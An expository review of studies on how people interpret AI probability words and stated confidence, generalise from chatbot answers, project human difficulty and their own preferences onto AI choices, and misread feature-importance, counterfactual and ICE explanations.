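People disagree about what a word such as "likely" means, as they do about a score of 12, although the word seems easier to understand. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects results from several decades of experiments. "Likely" meant 72 per cent on average in one study, and in another the middle half of the answers ran from 55 to 85 per cent. "Possible" is even vaguer. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret it to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42.

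The meaning of these words also depends on the event. People take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. If two events are equally common, they assume a higher probability for the one with worse consequences. A patient may therefore think a "possible" stroke is more probable than a "possible" headache, even if the doctor meant the same probability for both.

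Language models and people associate the same probability words with different numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to put a number on 11 such expressions and compared their answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models gave higher probabilities than people did, and differed from them most on "possible". Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80 per cent chance, when a human reader would assume about 65 per cent.

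In that example, the reader would have too little confidence in the prediction, so this mismatch cannot explain why people overestimate the accuracy of language models. It is also unclear how much the mismatch affects real conversations, because a model that translates "likely" as 80 per cent when asked may use the word for other probabilities when it writes an answer.

A percentage is less vague than words, but it may be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, while 79 per cent of their answers were right. They were more overconfident on harder questions, as people are. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so an upgrade may not make the percentages more trustworthy.

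People respond to a system's stated certainty. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Whether its advice was correct affected their confidence less.

Showing a probability may also help people resist wrong output, but it may make them less likely to accept correct output. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared people who saw a probability with people who saw an explanation written by a language model. The probability group recovered from 37.5 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 16.2 per cent in the explanation group, but agreed with 75.8 per cent of its correct predictions, compared with 84.2 per cent. The study found no statistical evidence that either the probability or the explanation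 made people more accurate than the prediction alone.

### How people judge fluent answers

Chatbots often give an answer and an explanation without saying how confident they are, so readers have to judge from the text whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers do this. In the study, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

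The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users do not normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For short-answer questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They used two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right, so lower is better. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if a model is right 80 per cent of the time, a person who rates their confidence in every answer at 80 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but their ratings do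 not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and type of question | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: people | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers selected questions to cover all levels of model confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 85 per cent of a broader set of trivia questions but only 63 per cent of the selected ones, so a person who expected its usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy. The selection of questions cannot explain the result for PaLM2, whose accuracy was about 50 per cent on both sets.

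In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much doubt they expressed. People gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure", which suggests that they can use verbal signs of doubt when a model provides them. They also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence, too small a difference to show that either was better.

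When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's discrimination between correct and incorrect answers rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because even when they recognised a doubtful answer, they did not know enough to replace it with a better one.

### Newer models and open-ended questions

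The models in this study are now several generations old. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closest to replicating it with a newer one, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer. High school graduates judged the model's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

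| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and a separate explanation of why it was right | 74% | 58% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The full reasoning improved people's judgments, since they accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. The separate explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 percentage points, or about four judgments in a group of this size.

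There is clearer evidence that participants' impression of the reasoning was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. The style of an explanation may matter less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that style substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

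Steyvers and colleagues found the large calibration gaps on multiple-choice questions. On short-answer questions, the gap between people and the model almost disappeared, but people were just as bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. This difficulty is therefore more likely to be a general problem than poor calibration. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) supports this with a fact-checking experiment in which people who had help from a model or from retrieved sources were fairly confident even in their wrong judgments.

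None of these experiments tested long answers to open-ended questions, and Steyvers and colleagues say it is unknown whether their results apply to such answers. People who ask a chatbot about their own work may know more than the participants did, and they can look things up. Knowledge seems to help people judge answers. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged 80 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 47 per cent among those who could not solve the problem.

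Long answers are also harder to check than multiple-choice answers because they make many claims. If a chatbot's reply contains ten independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. A reader who checks two or three, finds no mistake and trusts the whole reply will often miss an error.

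## What do people assume a system can do and is for?

A reader who checks a few claims in a chatbot's reply and trusts the rest is predicting that the other claims are just as good. Nobody can test a system on everything they might ask of it, so people rely on a mental model, a working idea of what the system does and how it will behave. A mental model can be useful without explaining how the system works. Someone can use a refrigerator without understanding thermodynamics, as long as she knows what will happen when she turns the dial. But people will make worse decisions if they are wrong about what a system can do or what its developers built it to do.

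### Generalising from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models.

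For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, a statistical model could partly predict the changes from the text of the questions. According to that model, a wrong answer about chemistry is likely to change what people expect on a question about metabolism, while a correct answer about a television sitcom does not change what they expect on arithmetic. The average predicted chance that someone would revise their estimate was higher after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a correct one (32 per cent).

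When a person answers one question correctly, it is sensible to expect them to do well on related ones, because someone who knows chemistry usually knows some biology. This works less well for language models. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also kept track of which positions three football players had swapped, then failed a nearly identical problem. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

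A more capable model can be worse to use if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If a user sees that the first model is limited and uses it only for arithmetic, she will get no wrong answers. If she concludes that the second is good at mathematics in general, she will also give it single-variable calculus problems, which it will get wrong.

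The evidence that this happens with real models is weak. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' performance. GPT-4 scored best when a user would hand over any question she thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, but worst when she required 99 per cent. They interpret this as a sign that larger models induce false confidence. However, the scores at the 99 per cent threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated them from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and used a statistical model to predict people's expectations instead of asking people about each system.

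### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People also judge how hard a task will be for AI by how hard it is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI* and explain why it distorts what people learn from a system's mistakes.

Suppose strong mathematics students fail an easy problem 2 per cent of the time and weak students fail it 20 per cent of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that a student is weak by 10. If the failure rates on a hard problem are 60 and 90 per cent, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones are the most informative about a person, but they are not especially informative about a system whose errors are unrelated to what humans find difficult.

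In August 2023, ChatGPT solved 82 per cent of the 414 school mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux gave it, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected both to do worse on problems that more people had failed. For every additional 10 percentage points of people who had failed a problem, predictions were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

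Children may make the same assumption. In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), children expected an AI to solve visual pattern puzzles partly because they found the puzzles easy themselves. Its wrong answers still surprised them after they had watched it fail repeatedly.

Projection can also lead people to use AI for everything or for nothing. Someone who sees a system beat humans at one task may infer that it is more able in general, and so must be better at a second task too. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

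Half of the participants worked with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. At the end, 34 per cent of them chose the AI for both kinds of problem, and 55 per cent chose the best policy. The other half saw the same performance from a "black box" with no human features, and 15 per cent of them chose the AI for both kinds of problem, while 73 per cent chose the best policy. Of the 20 problems that participants assigned in their final decision, using the AI for everything would solve about 13 on average, and the best policy about 14. This difference is small, but it would grow if people outperformed the AI by more on the easy problems.

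Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real answers from Dewey that other parents had rated as useless. Some answers contained errors that a person might make. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat. Other answers were bizarre, such as a discussion of baby food brands in reply to the same question. The bizarre errors reduced participants' trust by 75 per cent more than the human-like errors did. Afterwards, 39 per cent of those who had seen bizarre errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others.

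Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, because most of Dewey's answers were highly useful. The participants could not have known that from the failures they saw, and it is reasonable to wonder about a system that confuses car seats with baby food. The experiment did not measure whether systems that make bizarre errors also make more errors overall, so it cannot show whether the participants' inference was a mistake. The effect on use was also small in absolute terms, with about 6 people in one group and 15 in the other going on to use the chatbot.

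### Expecting one general intelligence

People may also expect an AI to be equally capable in every subject. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so any difference in the estimates had to come from what participants believed about people and AI.

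Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates by adapting item response theory, a method for scoring exams that explains a result by the difference between a person's ability and a problem's difficulty. They applied it to the abilities that participants thought their partners had, with a separate ability for each topic.

Participants noticed that an AI was better at some topics than others, but even after seeing its scores, they expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's. After the first round, participants with less accurate partners lowered their estimates for the AI by a similar amount in all four topics, although they had been underestimating it in mathematics and video games. People who assume an AI's abilities are this closely correlated are likely to rely on it too much where it is weak and too little where it is strong.

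They also expected more from AI overall. Participants who received no feedback thought that, out of 12 points, the AI scored 3 more than they did and another person scored 0.8 more. Feedback reduced the difference between AI and people, but by the last set, participants with accurate partners still rated the AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

People seemed to rely less on their own performance when they judged the AI than when they judged another person. Participants without feedback who thought they had done badly on a set expected another person to have done badly too, but expected much the same from the AI as before. This fits the results for mathematics problems, where how hard a problem was for humans influenced predictions about ChatGPT only half as much as predictions about people. People appear to start from what they know about humans and adjust too little for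 the machine.

### Three conditions for accurate prediction

People can nonetheless predict some complicated systems very well. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that an algorithm is predictable if it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** the idea behind it comes easily to mind in that setting.
- **Compact:** people can think of its behaviour as one idea. Likes, views and replies can count as one idea if people group them together as "engagement".
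- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the idea in the same way as the person would.

The researchers tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw a feed that one algorithm had ranked, without explanation. They then practised, with feedback, predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, before taking a final test without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

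| What the algorithm ranks by | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Most likes | None |
| How factual a post seems, as rated by the language model GPT-4o | None |
| Most first-person pronouns | Available |
| Writing quality, with the order reversed for some posts depending on their likes | Compact |
| Most likes, with random noise added | Aligned |

Participants predicted correctly 85 per cent of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54 per cent for the rest. Their accuracy was 80 per cent for the least predictable algorithm in the first group and 62 per cent for the most predictable in the second. An algorithm's computational complexity had little effect on their accuracy. They could predict the ratings of a large language model but not a simple count of pronouns, because it did not occur to them to count pronouns.

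When participants could not find the algorithm's rule, they usually chose a familiar one. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, such as likes and views, 44 per cent believed that it used engagement. Some added more factors after each wrong prediction, until their theory was too vague for any result to disprove. Others predicted well for the wrong reason. One participant was right 87 per cent of the time by putting shorter posts first, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. A mental model like this stops working when the correlation it relies on no longer holds.

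The alignment condition nearly restates the result, since a person who applies an idea exactly as the algorithm does will almost by definition predict the algorithm's output correctly. The more informative finding is that neither alignment alone nor any pair of conditions was enough for accurate prediction. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because the researchers chose posts that the algorithms ranked very high or very low. They used one kind of content and did not test personalised feeds.

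These conditions may explain why people do so much worse when they predict what a language model can do. "It will put the most factual posts first" is a familiar idea that people and the model largely apply in the same way. No such idea describes which questions a language model will get wrong. People instead judge by how hard a question is for humans, an idea that is available and compact but not aligned with the model's errors. Popowski and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they say their theory would need to be extended to cover predicting errors.

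### Mistaking what a score predicts

Someone who knows how well a system performs may still misunderstand its purpose. Developers build a predictive tool to estimate a particular outcome, called the target, and often choose one that their records happen to contain. The user may want to know something else.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a score from 1 to 20 for reports of child abuse or neglect. Like the Douglas County tool, it predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed workers and observed how they used the score. The workers were mainly concerned with whether a child was safe at the time of the call. Some knew that the tool predicted something else, which affected how much they relied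 on it.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose caring parents have dismissed a babysitter who injured their child. The report is serious and may need an urgent visit, but the county is unlikely to place the child in foster care. In another family, a long history with the agency may make placement fairly likely, even though the latest caller describes nothing dangerous. A worker who reads the score as a measure of present danger will underestimate the urgency of the first report and overestimate that of the second.

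Placement also depends on what caseworkers and judges decide, so the score partly predicts their decisions, including any bias in them. Whether such scores improve decisions is a separate question. Like child welfare workers, investigators and lawyers have also mistaken a tool's purpose.

### Assigning motives and minds to chatbots

A chatbot has no single purpose that a user could look up. People learn what it is for from advertisements, news reports and the way it talks, and these sources can lead them to experience the same system differently.

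Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs about AI*, described the same chatbot to different participants as having caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who perceived a caring motive found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated language model, and the conversations tended to reinforce what people already believed. This reinforcement is plausible because someone who expects kindness will probably write in a friendlier way and get a friendlier reply. However, not all participants believed what they were told, so differences between groups based on perceived motive may partly reflect what kinds of people were willing to see a chatbot as caring.

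In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used messages more like those in public debate. In November 2024, 470 people in the United States watched one of three short videos or none. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as potential companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering and feeling tired.

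The companion video raised the average rating for emotional capacities from 1.62 in the other groups to 2.15, and for cognitive capacities from 4.47 to 5.00. It had no effect on physical capacities such as feeling tired. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. Even so, with an average rating of 2.15 for emotional capacities, most people who saw the companion video still attributed little emotion to language models.

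Believing that a chatbot has more of a mind did not make people trust it more. Participants rated their trust in its output at 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. The motives experiment linked trust to a belief that the chatbot was caring, so believing a chatbot has good motives may affect trust in a way that only believing it has a mind does not. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different measures.

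Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and found the same effect on beliefs about mental capacities. Participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One stated that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on these inconsistent answers. Explaining how a system works may help people stay alert to its errors, at least during an experiment.

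### Expecting an AI to choose as you would

People who let an AI act for them need to know what it will choose. This is harder to judge when there is no right answer, such as when deciding how much to invest or donate, which depends on a person's preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) found that people expect an AI to choose as people generally do, and especially as they themselves would.

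They describe these expectations with a formula:

*predicted AI choice = average human choice + ρ × (own choice − average human choice) + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)*

The parameter *r* is the share of the gap between the AI's choices and the average person's that people foresee. Someone with an *r* of 0 expects the AI to choose as the average person does. He and colleagues call a low *r* anthropomorphic projection. *ρ* (rho) measures self-projection, or how much a person's own preferences influence their prediction. A person with correct beliefs has an *r* of 1 and a *ρ* of 0.

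Suppose people give away 27 out of 100 tokens on average, and an AI gives away 49. With an *r* of 0.2 and a *ρ* of 0.35, a person who would give 47 predicts that the AI will give about 38. Someone who would give nothing predicts about 22. Their predictions differ by 16 tokens, and both are too low.

In January 2025, the researchers gave 300 people in the United States nine decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, with small amounts of real money at stake. Participants then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot that had to decide for a busy human user. They saw the exact instructions given to the chatbot and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the correct answer. The correct answers came from GPT-4o, which had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

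To estimate *r*, He and colleagues used a measure called relative prediction accuracy:

*relative prediction accuracy = distance from the prediction to the human average ÷ (that distance + distance from the prediction to the AI's choice)*

The prediction, the human average and the AI's choice are all averages. A value of 0 means people predicted the human average, 1 means they predicted the AI's choice, and 0.5 means they predicted a point halfway between the two.

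| Decision | Average human choice | Average prediction | GPT-4o's choice | Relative prediction accuracy | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, 35% chance to triple it | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens in 60 days that would match 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
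| Gift from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the recipient | 28 | 30 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57 | 51 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess at two thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

In every decision, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. However, the measure makes the predictions for the first bet look more accurate than they were. GPT-4o bet less than people did, but participants predicted that it would bet more. Because the formula uses only distances, it can score a prediction that is off in the wrong direction as if it were slightly off in the right direction.

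Self-projection appeared in all nine decisions. To check whether participants were just repeating choices they remembered, the researchers also asked them to predict the AI's gift from 200 tokens, a decision they had not made themselves. People who had been generous in the other gift problems predicted a larger gift. Their bets explained far less of the variation in these predictions than their gifts did. This suggests that people project a preference, such as generosity, as well as a particular number.

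People project onto each other to a similar extent. When another 300 participants predicted the average choice of other people, *ρ* was slightly higher in most decisions, but their average predictions were much more accurate. A person's own choice is some evidence of what others will do, and the human average is a better starting point for predicting humans than for predicting GPT-4o.

These results seem to conflict with the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, in which people relied less on their own performance when judging an AI than when judging a person, but the two experiments asked about different things. Most people have reason to think that a computer knows more facts than they do. They have less reason to think it is more generous or patient, and may instead rely on what seems reasonable to them.

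### Experience with AI

He and colleagues found no evidence that these errors shrink with practice. People who used generative AI at least two days a week showed slightly less self-projection, but the difference of 0.06 in *ρ* was not statistically significant. For people with paid subscriptions, the difference was practically zero. People who had ever used a text chatbot showed slightly more self-projection than people who had not. Experienced users were also no more accurate at predicting GPT-4o's choices.

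The results do not rule out some benefit from experience. The estimate for frequent users is compatible with a reduction of up to 0.16, which would be substantial given a typical *ρ* of about 0.4. The researchers also compared existing users with non-users instead of giving anyone more experience. Ordinary use may teach people little about this, because someone who asks a chatbot to draft emails does not learn how it would divide 100 tokens.

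### How better alignment can leave users worse off

He and colleagues use their model to show that an AI can become better aligned with what people want and still leave its users worse off, because they may respond to the improvement by delegating decisions they should have kept.

Suppose a woman has to decide how much to donate to a charity. The right amount depends on how effective the charity is, which she does not know. She can donate her usual amount, spend time researching the charity, or let an AI decide. In the model, the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from the right amount. If her usual amount is typically off by 10, its loss is 100.

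The AI is off by 22, so its real loss is 484. But with an *r* of 0.5, she expects it to be off by only 11, for a loss of 121. She can lose at most 100 without the AI, so she does not delegate. A new version is off by only 18, for a real loss of 324, but she expects it to be off by 9, for a loss of 81. She now delegates whenever research would mean a loss of more than 81, and loses 324 instead of at most 100. A person with correct beliefs would use neither version, so the improvement could not hurt them.

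The values of *r* in the experiment were even lower. At 0.2, she would sometimes delegate to an AI that was off by almost 50. If the AI keeps improving, delegation will eventually become the better choice. The harm comes before then, when the AI is good enough that she delegates to it but she would still do better not to.

Self-projection can also leave someone with unusual preferences worse off than someone with even more unusual preferences, who can see that the AI will not suit her. Suppose the AI always makes the ideal choice for the average person, and *ρ* is 0.4. Someone whose ideal choice is 16 away from the average expects the AI to miss it by only 9.6, so she will sometimes delegate, and lose 256 when she does. Someone who is 17 away expects a miss of 10.2 and never delegates, so she loses at most 100.

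These results are about a model, and the experiment did not let anyone delegate. In practice, people may stop delegating when they see the consequences of a bad decision, but those who delegated to avoid learning about the problem may not see those consequences.

### What may change with newer models

He and colleagues expect self-projection to last longer than anthropomorphic projection. The values of *r* depend on how a particular model behaves, and future models may come closer to what people expect. The values already varied in 2025, when the researchers compared the same predictions with the choices of three other models. In 5 of 27 cases, all involving the two smaller models, the predictions were closer to the AI than to the human average. Participants did not know which model they were predicting, so part of the error in the main results may come from their having a different chatbot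 in mind.

People project their own preferences onto an AI regardless of what it chooses. If a generous person and a selfish person make different predictions about the same AI, at least one of them is wrong, however good the AI is. Personalised systems would narrow the gap between a user's preferences and the AI's choices, but He and colleagues think people may still project too much. People also project their current tastes onto their future selves, and those tastes may depend on circumstances the AI cannot observe.

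The specific failures found in the studies of ability are more likely to fade. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than ChatGPT did in 2023, and Vafa and colleagues note that people may generalise differently as they understand the technology better. Dreyfuss and Raux expect the underlying problem to remain wherever how hard a task is for humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. If errors become rarer but no easier to foresee, users will have fewer chances to learn where they occur.

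## How do people fill in what a system leaves out?

People also use their mental models to fill in what a system's output leaves out. Suppose the hotline worker's screen shows a score of 14 and gives earlier reports about the family as the main reason. She may want to know whether the score would fall if the parents accepted help, but the explanation does not cover this. She may know that a grandmother has moved in, which is not in the tool's data. She may also notice that the screen shows no warning of immediate danger, which could mean that the tool checked and found none or that it never checks.

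When a system leaves a question unanswered, people often answer it with an assumption, without noticing, instead of leaving it open. This gap-filling can improve a decision when the person knows a relevant fact, but it can do harm when they have only a guess.

### What three common explanations can show

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about explanations of a credit decision. A neural network scored applicants from 0 to 100 using six facts about them, such as how many loans they had held and how often they paid on time. Applicants needed 50 for a higher credit limit, and an applicant called Alex scored 31. The participants saw three explanations of his score, one at a time:

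- **Feature importance** shows how many points each fact, or feature, added to Alex's score or took away from it. It does not show what would happen if the feature changed.
- **A counterfactual** shows the smallest set of changes that would have given Alex a different result. It does not show which features were most responsible for the 31.
- **Individual conditional expectation (ICE)** draws a curve for each feature, showing the score Alex would get at every value if nothing else about him changed. It does not show how much his current value contributed to the 31, or whether the curve would look the same for anyone else.

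For each explanation, participants answered four questions using only the information it showed, though no single explanation showed enough to answer all four. They named the three features with the biggest impact, and said whether the current value of a particular feature had helped or hurt Alex. They also said whether increasing that feature would raise or lower his score, and what he could change to reach a score of 50.

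Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when it lacked the answer, they rarely said that the answer was missing. The table gives the number of participants, out of nine, who drew an unsupported inference.

| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value help or hurt? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
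| Would increasing it raise the score? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

All nine also assumed that Alex's ICE curves applied to other applicants.

These inferences can be wrong even when they sound reasonable. One participant saw that three features had lowered Alex's score and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But suppose the model gives its highest scores to people who have had five or six loans. With everything else unchanged, Alex would score 33 with eight loans, 31 with his actual nine, and 29 with ten. If his score averages 35 when his number of loans is replaced with those of other applicants, his feature importance chart will show that this feature lowered his score by 4 points. Yet increasing his number of loans to ten would lower his score by another 2 points.

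Suppose a second applicant also scores 31 and is identical to Alex except that she has had only two loans. Her chart shows the same 4-point loss, but a third loan might raise her score to 33. The chart compares each applicant with the average, and cannot show whether they have had too many loans or too few.

Another participant saw that the on-time payment rate had the steepest ICE curve and concluded that it had affected Alex's score most. A steep curve means that changing the rate would change the score a lot. But if Alex's rate is about average, it may have barely raised or lowered the score.

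Xuan and colleagues call these "leaky explanations", after a programmers' term for a simplified interface that works until the user needs a detail it hides. A reader can see whether an ICE curve rises without knowing how the software drew it, but to understand why the curve can't rank the features, they have to know that the software varied one feature and kept the others fixed.

The counts may understate how often participants drew unsupported conclusions. Participants added up the gains from several ICE curves to work out how Alex could reach 50, and Xuan and colleagues treat this as supported. But each curve shows the effect of changing only one feature, and in a neural network the effect of changing two features together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers stopped recruiting because the later interviews revealed no substantially new patterns, but nine interviews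 can't establish how common any of these mistakes is.

### Why more explanations did not help

People can keep using an explanation that lacks the answer even when they also have one that contains it. Participants next saw all three explanations on a single dashboard. Together, the explanations could answer every question, but participants tended to choose a favourite and use it for all of them. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw a similar ranking in the feature importance chart, and took the agreement as proof that ICE curves can rank features. Another couldn't make sense of the feature importance chart and ignored it.

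Participants then asked a chatbot questions, and it chose a suitable explanation for each one. It gave them the right information but did not explain why their earlier inference was wrong. One participant still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important, even after reading about feature importance. Another still preferred getting the ranking from ICE because it also showed what would happen if Alex's circumstances changed.

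### Stating an explanation's limits

Research on teaching has found that people correct a misconception more readily when they learn why it is wrong and what to believe instead. Xuan and colleagues applied this finding to their chatbot. The new version, Explanation Navigator, uses a language model to work out what a person wants to know and checks this against a description of the current explanation's limits. If someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature matters most, the chatbot explains why the curve does not show this, and then displays a feature importance chart.

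The researchers tested it online with 316 people, who each saw either feature importance or ICE. One group received the explanation with a short description. A second group could also question a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits. A third used the full version, which also supplied a suitable explanation. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

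Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without using a chatbot. The explanation contained enough information to answer only four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option for every question. The table shows how often participants chose it for those six.

| Help before the test | Feature importance | ICE |
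|---|---|---|
| Short description only | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also gave a suitable explanation | 66% | 61% |

Most questions had three or four options, so people who received only a description did no better than chance, and they did worse than chance with ICE. They did much better on questions the explanation could answer, getting 68 per cent right for feature importance.

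People who used the full version of a chatbot seem to have learned where the limits were. If they had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on the answerable questions, but their accuracy on these rose by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation.

The test conditions still favoured the tool, because its descriptions covered the mistakes found in the interviews and participants answered the same kinds of question a few minutes after using it. No group used a chatbot that gave a suitable explanation without stating any limits, so the evidence that such an explanation is not enough comes from the nine interviews. The researchers also measured how well people understood explanations, not whether explanations reduce over-reliance.

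According to an automated analysis, 78 per cent of the questions people typed were about something the current explanation could not show. For feature-importance explanations, people told only about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people given only the description. A developer who wants satisfied users may therefore have a reason to leave out the limits.

### Reminding people what the system did not observe

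Sometimes people can fill the gap with information the tool lacks. A hotline worker, for example, has heard the caller, while the tool has only records. Reminding her of this seems sensible. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) tested such reminders with 664 people in the United States who predicted house prices.

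Participants saw eight facts about each house and a price predicted by a model. The researchers had removed three of the eight from the model's data: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. This reduced the model's accuracy from 81 to 70 per cent. Participants practised on 12 houses, seeing the true price after each, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. One group received no reminder, and another learned at the start which facts the model lacked. For a third group, the screen also highlighted those facts for every house.

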